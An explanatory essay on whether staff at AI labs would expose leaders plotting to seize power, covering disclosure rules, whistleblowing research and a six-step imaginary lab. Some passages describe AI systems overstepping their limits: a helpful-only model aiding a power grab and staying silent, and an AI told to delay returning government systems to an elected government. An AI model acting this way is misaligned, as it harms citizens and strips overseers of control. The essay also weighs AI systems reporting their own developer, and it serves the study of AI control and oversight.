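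California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and to submit a summary of these assessments every quarter. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to build or check other models. Neither specifies what developers must disclose about internal use, or how much of it the public should see. A developer could probably satisfy both without revealing that only five people had access to its best model.

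Charnock and colleagues propose much more specific disclosures. Developers would report roughly how many employees can use each internal model and how senior they are, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how long models run without human direction. The most sensitive details would go only to regulators and trusted third parties.

The number of people with access and the share of changes that people review roughly indicate how many potential witnesses there are. If the number with access fell from 2,000 to 12, a regulator could ask why without waiting for an employee to accuse anyone. Leaders plotting a power grab might lie to the regulator, but an employee could recognise that false statement as easily as the falsehoods at Theranos or Volkswagen.

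Even if a lab lets outsiders in, the public may not learn what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Anthropic's reason is believable, but a lab with something to hide could give the same one.

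Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor its figures, verify its safety practices and report incidents. This would add human witnesses who don't work for the company while automation removes those who do. So far this is one company's plan, and leaders plotting a power grab could presumably end it.

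### Could an AI system report its own developer?

A chief executive who uses AI systems in place of staff still has to give them instructions. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore proposes that labs set up their systems to alert independent parties, such as auditors or officials, whenever somebody asks for help with a coup.

Having AI systems raise the alarm goes further than having them refuse to help. A refusal denies the plotters some help, but nobody else hears about it, and the plotters can try another system. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that someone who secretly controlled 10% of a country's military AI systems might succeed if the other 90% did nothing in the confusion. Systems that raised the alarm could give people a chance to respond.

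Anthropic has so far asked Claude to refuse to help with a power grab, but not to report one. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things the company forbids absolutely.

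But Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic says that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has not set up ways to handle such reports. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has some specialised models that don't fully fit it.

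OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October 2026. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company had already opposed AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few". The Spec opens with firm commitments that OpenAI calls red lines. One in the *Model Spec* (2025) is that nobody should ever use its models for severe harms such as acts of violence, and another is that nobody should use them to erode participation in civic life. The first would cover a violent coup, and the second many quieter ways of taking power. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the update left the red lines unchanged.

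A new section on oversight may matter more for exposure. OpenAI now wants its models to actively support human oversight and to flag any evidence that someone has compromised it, such as signs that a chief executive has escaped the usual monitoring. The flag would be useful only if someone other than the chief executive read it.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that AI systems should be able to blow the whistle, including on the company that made them, but only under rules that others have set in advance. Their proposed arrangement works roughly as follows:

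1. A monitoring body, which could be human or automated, checks what an AI system does against the rules that apply to it, including its duties of secrecy.
2. If the system discloses a secret in order to accuse its maker, it must use an authorised channel. The channels run from the company's own compliance office to an independent auditor and then a regulator. The system starts with the compliance office unless the case is urgent, and the report moves up if that office fails to deal with it.
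3. The monitoring body checks that the system had legitimate access to the information, that the accusation is a serious one, and that reliable evidence doesn't contradict it.
4. If the report passes, the monitoring body replaces the system's identity with a pseudonym, limits who can see the disclosed material and opens an investigation. It treats a disclosure that fails these tests as an unauthorised leak.

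The usual first step, reporting to the compliance office, is a poor fit for a power grab because that office works for the accused. Any report would therefore have to rely on the exception for urgent cases. Slavkovik and colleagues also note that an AI system can have information about its specification and the tasks it receives, but generally not about how its maker behaves. If an executive divided a plan into harmless-looking tasks, each system might have too little information to report it, much as an engineer at a carmaker might see only one component.

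### False alarms and misuse

The systems would also raise false alarms. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point to requests that resemble ordinary lobbying and to searches for security flaws, which someone may intend to fix or to exploit. Researchers also have good reasons to make suspicious requests, for example to test whether a model would help with a coup. And misuse might become visible only over many separate sessions.

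Even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attempts would be rare. Suppose that AI agents at a lab make a billion decisions a month, as Anthropic's did in August, and that a detector wrongly reports one in ten million, a rate chosen for illustration. The detector would raise 100 false alarms a month, or 1,200 a year, and in nearly every year none of its reports would involve a real plot. Human reviewers could cope with that many cases, since Anthropic's reviewers already receive about 50 transcripts a week. But a regulator or member of Congress who received 1,200 baseless accusations of treason a year would soon stop reading them.

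People could also misuse an AI system that reports wrongdoing. Someone might feed it forged documents so that it accuses a rival, or exploit the reporting channel to extract a company's secrets. Slavkovik and colleagues list the risk to secrets among the reasons companies would resist building such systems, along with the cost and the loss of their information advantage over users. It is also legally unsettled who would be liable for a false report, and whether an engineer who built a system that made a true one would be protected.

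Screening would reduce these problems, but there would be little time for it if a plot lasted only weeks. For the next few years, it seems more realistic to have AI systems flag suspicious requests to a group of human reviewers, some from outside the company, than to let the systems contact the authorities directly. The company would still have to let outsiders see what its executives ask for.

### The accused controls the training

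A company can fire or threaten a human whistleblower, but it can't change that person's values the way it can change an AI system's. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them. Anthropic has the same control over Claude. If the leaders of either company wanted a model that would help them seize power and keep quiet about it, they would have the authority to order one. They might not need new training if they could use a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones.

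Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose. They still expect the safeguards to help, partly because many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. A government could also require some safeguards by law or contract, and a chief executive acting alone could not cancel those. A company would need an excuse to drop the rest, and would find it harder to justify dropping a safeguard that placed little burden on it.

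While people still do much of the work, they could also witness the removal of a safeguard. An executive who wanted to delete the rule against helping with coups, or disconnect the line to an outside auditor, would need engineers to make the change or would risk their noticing it. Most of them would understand such an order at once, but they would be less likely to see the purpose of an order to build another factory. If the leaders waited until AI systems ran the training, they could give the order to those systems instead, and no engineer would have to see it.

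## Do people report harm that has no victims yet?

Even an engineer who saw an order to remove a safeguard would have to care enough to report it. Erika Cheung had an obvious reason to care at Theranos, because patients were relying on the faulty tests. In the months before a power grab, nobody would yet be ill or have lost money. A sceptic could argue that insiders who would act to protect a patient from a false blood test would not act over something as remote as a country's future loss of self-government.

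The argument combines three differences between the patient and the country. Unlike the public, the patient is a particular person and has already been harmed. The false result also harms only one person, while a power grab would harm millions. These differences don't always occur together. Nobody can name the victims of a future plane crash, but an engineer can easily name people whom a power grab would harm, including their own family.

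### Named victims and statistics

In psychology, the identifiable victim effect is the tendency to do more for a particular person than for people described by numbers. In 1987, for example, the American public donated more than $700,000 for one child, "Baby Jessica", who had fallen into a well in Texas.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested the effect with real money. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics about hunger in Africa, while others had a photograph and a short description of one little girl. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about the girl and $1.17 after reading the statistics.

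Half the participants had first read a short lesson about the effect. They gave $1.36 for the girl and $1.26 in response to the statistics, so the lesson reduced giving to the girl without increasing giving to the statistical victims. If whistleblowing works the same way, training lab staff to take abstract harms as seriously as concrete ones might not make them more willing to report.

An earlier pair of experiments comes closer to testing how people respond to harm that has no victims yet. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, let participants who had kept their money share it with others who had lost theirs. People gave more when the losers had already been chosen by chance than when they were about to be chosen, although they knew the losers only by a number. Similarly, donors gave more towards building a house for a needy family if they read that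 the family "has been selected" than if they read that it "will be selected", though neither group learned which family it was.

Later research has cast doubt on the effect. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification explains about 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. The effect seemed reliable mainly in narrow conditions, such as an appeal with a photograph of a single poor child. In 2024, Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with the little girl. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their attempt as a failure. Identification explained 0.0% of the variation in donations (the 95% confidence interval had an upper limit of 0.3%), compared with about 6% in the original.

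Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the studies that Lee and Feeley had combined. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they put the average correlation at 0.002. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, from Replication Index, objects that their statistical method can pull real effects towards zero. But even Lee and Feeley's 0.05 is far too small to explain why staff speak out at some companies and not at others.

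Giving away a dollar or two is also very different from accusing an employer. An accusation needs a culprit as well as a victim, and Small and colleagues describe another study in which people felt angrier at wrongdoers who were identified, and punished them more. Staff who discovered a power grab would know whom to be angry with, even if the victims were still a whole population rather than particular people.

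### The number of victims

People tend to respond more to the proportion of a group that suffers than to the number of victims. In an example from Small and colleagues, ten deaths cause great concern in a community of 200 but very little in a country of many millions. This might be why single victims attract so much sympathy, since one child in a well is 100% of a group of one.

A power grab would take self-government from 100% of a country's citizens, so on this account its scale should not weaken people's reactions much. The pollution from Volkswagen's cars was a better example of a drop in the bucket, because it slightly raised the risk of illness for a very large number of people. According to a review by Fischer and colleagues (2024), *The role of personality in whistleblowing*, people are also more likely to report serious wrongdoing than minor wrongdoing, and taking over a country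 is among the most serious kinds. At the planning stage, though, an employee would have to weigh that seriousness against the chance that there was no plot. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that the chief executive is plotting may well decide to wait.

### Experiments on reporting

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, studied a decision much closer to the real one. They assigned 471 students in California to be either members of small firms or members of the public. Each firm had a manager and two employees. The manager could double the firm's bonus fund by breaking the law, but doing so cost each of six members of the public $1. The employees got a share of the fund and had to say in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and the public got nothing back.

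In about half of the sessions, members of the public knew that law-breaking cost them money. In the others, they knew only whether managers had broken the law, and the employees were aware of this. When employees could expect neither a reward nor any reaction from the public, 5 out of 22 (23%) reported if the public knew about the harm, and 5 out of 26 (19%) if it did not. Across all versions of the experiment, the figures were 31% and 34%. Whether the public knew about the harm made almost no difference on its own.

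Reporting did change when members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. Butler and colleagues estimate that this lowered reporting by about 16 percentage points if the public was unaware of the harm and raised it by about 16 if the public was aware. The increase came entirely from sessions that also offered a reward, where reporting rose from 21% to 57%. Without a reward, it fell from 23% to 18%. Each version had only 20 to 34 employees, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

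Before a power grab, citizens would be like the unaware public in the experiment. An insider who spoke up early might expect them to see a disloyal employee with a strange story. Butler and colleagues draw a similar contrast between Daniel Ellsberg and Edward Snowden. Many Americans regard Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War in 1971, as a hero, while Snowden divides opinion. They suggest this may be partly because the harm Snowden revealed was more diffuse and harder to measure. If they are right, the lack of visible victims deters insiders more by making them doubt that anyone will thank them than by leaving them unmoved.

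The stakes were tiny, however, and most decisions had no consequences. Few managers broke the law, and an employee's report took effect in only 3 of the 103 firms. People may also misjudge what they would do in real life. *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia and found that the same factors influenced hypothetical and real decisions to report, but that employees underestimated how strongly some of them, including retaliation, would affect a real decision. Fischer and colleagues cite a survey in which 39% of Australian public employees who had witnessed wrongdoing at work disclosed it, not far from the 33% of employees in the experiment who chose to report. But the survey covered every kind of wrongdoing, most of it presumably much less dramatic than a power grab.

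None of these studies compares reporting a past harm with reporting a future one, the comparison that matters most here. Butler's employees decided in advance whether to report a specific offence, and they would know for certain if it happened. An insider at a lab might instead have to report a plan that the people behind it could abandon or deny. But that report could also prevent the harm. About a fifth of Butler's employees were willing to pay to punish a manager even when doing so could not help the victims, and more might pay if it could.

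### Loyalty to whom?

Sympathy for victims competes with loyalty to colleagues. Across five studies, *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) found that people who put fairness above loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing. Prompting people to think about one value or the other also shifted their choices. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) found that people were more likely to report wrongdoing if they were more concerned for people outside the organisation, and less likely if they were more loyal to it. In Butler's experiment, employees who owed more of their earlier earnings to their teammates were also less willing to report the manager.

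But people can be loyal to a country as well as to a company. In 2020, Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook had recently dismissed, described feeling "caught between my loyalties to the company and my loyalties to the world". Zhang had alleged in an internal memo, which had leaked, that the company let politicians around the world misuse its platform.

van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025), in *Conflicting Loyalties*, start from Zhang's case and argue that thinking abstractly brings larger groups, such as society, to mind. If so, it should make loyal people more willing to report, because they will see society as the group they owe something to. In one of their experiments, 192 online workers wrote about the importance of either loyalty or fairness. They then judged another worker who had supposedly ignored instructions to write out the numbers from one to thirty in words. Those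 who had written about loyalty rated the offence as a clearer breach of the rules if it was a year old (5.09 out of 7) than if it was a day old (4.44). For those who had written about fairness it was the other way round, at 4.76 and 5.41.

Taken at face value, this means the remoteness of a power grab could make the most loyal staff more willing to speak up, which is the opposite of what the sceptic expects. But the evidence is thin, because the offence was trivial and was distant in the past, not in the future. The prompts about loyalty and fairness also had no reliable effect on their own in either experiment, unlike in earlier work by Waytz and colleagues. In a third study, with 355 people, abstract thinking was associated with a slightly stronger sense of belonging to humanity, but had almost no correlation with approval of whistleblowing (0.04).

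Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers, nearly all of whom had moral motives, and found only two who had clearly hesitated because of what a report might do to the organisation. This could mean that loyalty to an employer is a weak deterrent, but it could equally mean that loyal employees stayed silent and so never entered the sample.

### The company cases

Theranos and Volkswagen seem to support the sceptic, though the other two companies fit less well. Insiders exposed Theranos, which had individual patients. Outsiders caught Volkswagen, whose victims were statistical, since nobody could say whose illness came from its exhaust fumes.

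| Case | Could anyone name the victims? | Had the harm happened when an insider first objected? | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | Yes, individual patients | Yes | Insiders and a reporter |
| Volkswagen | No, people breathing the air | No, the cars were still in development | Outside testers |
| Boeing | Not before the crashes | No | A fatal crash |
| Facebook | Mostly not, users in surveys and data | Yes | An insider |
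| A power grab | Yes, every citizen | Not until late in the plot | Unknown |

Frances Haugen, Zhang and Christopher Wylie all spoke publicly about damage to large, anonymous groups. Haugen exposed harms that Facebook's own researchers had mostly measured as averages. Zhang's memo and Wylie's disclosures concerned political manipulation. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) recounts how Wylie revealed that Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy where he had worked, had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target voters. At Boeing, Ed Pierson spoke up before the first crash, when nobody could have named a victim, but he and the Volkswagen engineers who objected early did so inside their companies.

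Even a perfect pattern in four cases would be weak evidence. Suppose two of the four companies had identifiable victims, and insiders exposed only those two. This would happen by chance one time in six even if victims made no difference to which two companies insiders exposed. The companies also differed in other ways that matter. For example, some of Volkswagen's engineers had written the illegal software themselves, so going to a regulator would have meant confessing.

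### The insider as a future victim

The strongest reply to the sceptic is that a power grab would harm potential whistleblowers and the people close to them. Cheung did not depend on Theranos for blood tests, but an engineer at a lab would have to live under whatever government the lab's leaders set up, and so would the engineer's parents, children and friends.

In a laboratory experiment, Schmolke and Utikal (2016, *Whistleblowing*) found that insiders harmed by misconduct were more likely to report it than those who had lost nothing or had gained from it. This supports the reply, but reporting also restored the original payoffs, so victims could get their money back. An employee at an AI lab could not count on recovering their losses this way. They might also expect to gain from the plot if the leaders had promised them a good position in the new order.

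Shared harm creates another problem, because each witness can hope that somebody else will take the risk. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that n people know about a plot, that speaking costs the speaker c, and that everyone loses L if nobody speaks. If they all care only about themselves and each stays silent with the same probability q, they are indifferent between speaking and waiting when the cost of speaking equals the expected loss from silence:

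c = L × qⁿ⁻¹

The chance that all n witnesses stay silent is qⁿ, or (c/L)ⁿᐟ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. If speaking out is a tenth as bad for a witness as living under the new regime, that chance is 1% with two witnesses and about 9.5% with 50, because each relies on the others to speak. Butler and colleagues deliberately avoided this problem in their experiment by acting on only one employee's choice in each firm.

By the same formula, a power grab might be harder to hide than a fraud. If living under the new regime would be 100 times as bad as the harm a witness would suffer for speaking, the chance that all 50 witnesses stay silent falls below 1%. This optimistically assumes that every witness understands what is going on and believes that speaking would stop it. But real witnesses also care about other people, which should make them more willing to speak than the formula implies.

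Staff at AI labs have publicly warned about harms that AI had not yet caused, so the lack of victims does not keep all of them quiet. But warning that a technology might turn out badly is easier than accusing a particular chief executive of treason, and it doesn't require being right about anyone's intentions.

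## Would staff recognise a power grab presented as the lab's mission?

An employee has to be able to tell a plot to seize power apart from the lab's ordinary work before accusing the chief executive of it. Staff at Volkswagen and Theranos could compare what they saw with a legal limit or a quality check.

No such limit exists for the power of a lab's leaders. Restricting a model to a few people could protect it from thieves or give those few exclusive access. Racing to build stronger AI could stop a dictator from getting it first or help someone become one. A lab that runs computer systems for a government might be providing a useful service or making the government dependent on it. An honest leader and a plotter could give the same orders for the same stated reasons, and some leaders might begin honestly and only later see a chance to seize power.

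Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy. People might struggle to distinguish a permanent shift of power from normal corruption. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives a similar warning about people gradually losing control to AI. Both mainly describe slow changes in society, but an employee watching a plot from inside would have the same trouble recognising it.

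### Six steps at an imaginary lab

Suppose the following happens at a lab over two or three years.

1. Somebody tries to steal the lab's best model. The lab cuts the number of staff who can use it from 2,000 to 200.
2. The lab stops telling outsiders what the model can do, because the details would help competitors and hostile governments.
3. A less careful competitor is catching up. To stay ahead, the lab cuts outside safety testing of its next model from eight weeks to one.
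4. The chief executive and three deputies start using the new model without keeping any record of what they ask it to do. They explain that thieves could learn the lab's plans from the records.
5. Attackers break into government computers. The government is short of experts, so it hires the lab to run the systems that pay pensions and move military supplies. After a year, only the lab's AI understands the software.
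6. Voters elect a government that wants to end the contract. The chief executive tells the AI to delay the handover, because the new ministers' plans would put lives at risk.

An elected government is entitled to end a contract and the lab has no right to overrule it, so delaying the handover is the clearest abuse. But by then the lab already controls the pensions and the military supplies, so an employee who waits to be certain may act too late.

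A reasonable employee should object when the executives stop keeping records. The risk of theft is a good reason to encrypt the records or have an outside auditor keep them, but it doesn't justify keeping none. Without records, nobody could later check whether the executives had used the model honestly. The earlier steps call for questions more than objections: who chose the 200 people, whether a regulator still learns what the model can do, and when the longer testing will resume. The government contract could be proper if the government could still run the systems without the lab.

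Objecting to a step is much easier to justify than accusing someone of a plot. Suppose an employee starts out thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the leaders are plotting. By Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a plot by how many times likelier that evidence is if there is a plot than if there isn't. The multipliers in this table are invented for illustration, and the calculation treats each step as independent evidence.

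| Step | Times likelier if there is a plot | Chance of a plot afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer staff can use the model | 1.5 | 0.15% |
| Outsiders hear less about it | 1.5 | 0.22% |
| Shorter safety testing | 1.5 | 0.34% |
| Executives keep no records | 10 | 3.3% |
| Government contract | 2 | 6.3% |
| Delayed handover | 20 | 57% |

When the executives stop keeping records, an employee who accused them of plotting would be wrong about 29 times out of 30, but one who complained about the missing records would be right whatever the executives intended. Staff can therefore obstruct a power grab without recognising it, as long as they notice when a safeguard disappears. However, a complaint about record-keeping makes a much weaker news story than one about faulty blood tests, and managers can dismiss it as a quarrel over procedure.

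The table's figures also apply only to someone who sees everything. An employee who never learned about the missing records would put the chance of a plot at only 0.7% after the government contract. Someone who joined the lab that year might think the secrecy and short testing were normal there.

Instructions can be dangerous because of what they leave out. Forethought describes an army that buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis. The robots' makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. An engineer on that project could read every instruction and find nothing objectionable.

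### What OpenAI's founders noticed in 2017

OpenAI's founders had to make this kind of judgement about one another. Their project began partly as a race against Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that somebody would probably build AI anyway, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", according to court documents in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. In a 2016 email, Musk worried about what would happen if Google's DeepMind won. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes him as saying DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

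By the summer of 2017 the founders had agreed that OpenAI, then a nonprofit, needed a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars. OpenAI (2024) says that Musk demanded most of the shares, the post of chief executive and absolute control. But Musk wrote in an email that September that he would "unequivocally have initial control", and that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence.

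On 20 September, two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", although OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". (OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) Musk had said that he did not want such control, but Sutskever and Brockman replied that his behaviour in the negotiation suggested otherwise, and that it was a bad idea to let anyone become a dictator if they chose to. They also asked why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive, since his stated reasons kept changing.

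Musk answered nine minutes later that this was the final straw, and threatened to stop funding OpenAI. He left its board the following February.

Sutskever and Brockman had recognised a danger in an arrangement that its proposer could defend as temporary and necessary. They did so by asking what the structure would allow Musk to do, without proving what he intended. That is encouraging, but they noticed only when they were about to make their final commitment. They admitted that they had been afraid to raise their concerns, that thoughts of financial return had influenced them, and that they had not seriously considered what success would mean because the idea seemed so hubristic. Both were founders who knew the terms in detail, and they were running an organisation whose purpose was to prevent that danger. An engineer who heard about the terms secondhand would have found the danger harder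 to recognise.

They also raised the matter only with the people concerned. The public learned of it about seven years later, when Musk sued OpenAI and the emails came out, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts. OpenAI published its own selection of the emails to defend itself, so they don't give a neutral picture of Musk's aims.

### Good causes and small steps

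Psychologists have studied both features of the imaginary lab: a worthy purpose, and a series of steps each only slightly worse than the last. The best-known experiment, reported in Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), combined them. Milgram told 40 men that they were helping with research on punishment and learning. Each man was instructed to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The shocks were fake, but the men didn't know that. All 40 went as far as 300 volts, and 26 continued to 450.

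In most later versions of Milgram's experiment, the person receiving the shocks asked at 150 volts to be let out. Dominic Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, combined eight versions and found that people who refused to go on were most likely to stop at that point. The louder expressions of pain that followed had no similar effect. This suggests that people notice somebody withdrawing consent more readily than gradually increasing harm. At the imaginary lab, nobody clearly says no until the new government tries to end the contract. If an outside auditor asked for the executives' records and was refused, staff would have a clear refusal to notice much earlier.

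Appeals to a good cause also seem to increase cooperation. In *Nothing by Mere Authority* (Haslam, Reicher and Birney, 2014), people continued with an increasingly objectionable online task for longer when the instructions appealed to the value of the science than when they were plain orders. If lab staff are similar, a chief executive who invoked the mission would get more cooperation than one who only gave orders.

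Milgram's participants judged their own actions, whereas a potential whistleblower judges somebody else's. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) had participants check other people's estimates of the money in jars of coins, knowing that the estimators had a reason to inflate them. The checkers approved more of the inflated estimates when the exaggeration grew gradually than when it appeared all at once. This experiment is the closest match to the six steps, but other researchers need to confirm the result. In 2025 Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure over manipulated data in other papers, although she denies any misconduct.

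All these experiments were short and involved strangers, who had little to lose by walking out. Lab staff have months to think and can compare notes, which could help a great deal. In another of Milgram's versions, only 4 of 40 people continued to the end after two actors posing as participants refused to go on. One engineer who objected to the missing records could alert the rest to the problem. But lab employees have chosen to work for the lab's mission, while Milgram's volunteers had no such attachment to his research.

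### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People at the labs disagree about how much authority AI itself should have, which could make an abuse harder to spot. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article published on 25 November, cites unnamed sources who said some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity would hand authority to AI far more capable than people, and in many cases should, provided that it could do so safely. The article also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

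Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had publicly opposed giving up control, without naming Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also pointed to his earlier essays and interviews calling for democratic oversight. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the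 topic. Axios stood by its report.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei.

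Axios did not accuse Anthropic's leaders of wanting power for themselves, and its report, which relied on unnamed sources, doesn't show how many employees hold the view it described. The dispute matters here because whoever controlled an AI system with authority over people would also gain power. Staff who believed that AI should make life-critical decisions might think the imaginary chief executive was saving lives by delaying the handover.

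Amodei's distinction between performing tasks and governing would help staff with the clearest cases. Paying pensions is a task, and refusing to return the pension system to an elected government is governing. But an AI that decides whose disputed claim to pay first is doing both. His reply also included a more useful principle, that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. An Anthropic employee could quote that against an Anthropic executive who cited public safety as a reason to keep control.

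Fatalism could also weaken staff's judgement. In an October lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He said people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged the audience to reject the consensus (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*). He later published the lecture as an essay of personal views, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). An employee who thinks somebody is bound to end up in control may ask only whether their own boss would be better than the alternatives.

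### The mission as a standard

Theranos also had an inspiring mission, yet Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz recognised the fraud. Holmes promised easier blood tests for everyone, and staff who believed in that had more reason to worry about wrong results. Some may have told themselves that the device would soon work and that a little deception would give the company time to fix it. But the failed quality checks showed that the company was breaking its promise to patients.

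A mission can give lab staff a similar standard if it covers the leaders' own power. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promises that if a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. An employee could cite that promise against a chief executive who wanted to race regardless of the consequences. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which asks for OpenAI to be held to its founding documents, quotes Brockman as saying the goal is for AGI to go well, not for OpenAI to be the one that builds it.

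The same charter could help the chief executive. It says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to have enough influence, and that it expects to publish less of its research for safety and security reasons. Those passages would support two of the first three steps at the imaginary lab. People could also argue about what "unduly" means and which rivals have good values.

Leaders can also issue new principles. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few" and said that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI by themselves. But he also foresaw periods when OpenAI might have to trade some of people's "empowerment" for more "resilience". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* observes that Altman's remedy is to give everyone access to AI, which would allow OpenAI to remain a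 central provider. The charter can't quietly disappear, though, because OpenAI promised in an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) that its restructured company would publish it and keep the nonprofit's mission.

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding commitments in court. He accused Altman and OpenAI of breaking a promise to remain a nonprofit, and asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

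Sutskever and Brockman had more success appealing to the mission in 2017, when they quoted it to Musk, and OpenAI rejected his terms. But Musk needed their agreement, whereas a chief executive doesn't need a mid-level engineer's. An engineer who accused the leaders of concentrating power "unduly" would have to persuade a board or a regulator to interpret the word the same way.

A more specific rule would help that engineer more. If the imaginary lab's charter barred executives from using a model without leaving a record, anyone who saw the fourth step would know it was a breach, just as a technician at Theranos knew when a test had failed.

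## Does the law protect an insider when no law has been broken?

American law mostly protects employees who report violations of the law. Fraud always breaks the law, but the early steps of a power grab may not. A technician who reported a failed quality check at Theranos was reporting a breach of rules that medical laboratories had to follow. An engineer who objects to what an AI lab's leaders do with their own model may have no such rule to cite.

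An employer can still dismiss a legally protected employee, but the employee can then sue, which should make employers more cautious and employees a little braver. People do speak up without legal protection, but fear of retaliation was one of the most common deterrents even among Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers.

### Which reports American law protects

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular fields, such as nuclear energy and airlines, according to CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. It has often acted only after a disaster. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces one major law to the collapse of Enron and another to the 2008 financial crisis. Federal law protects federal employees who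 report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken the law. For employees of private companies, it mostly protects reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, which generally don't include warnings about AI.

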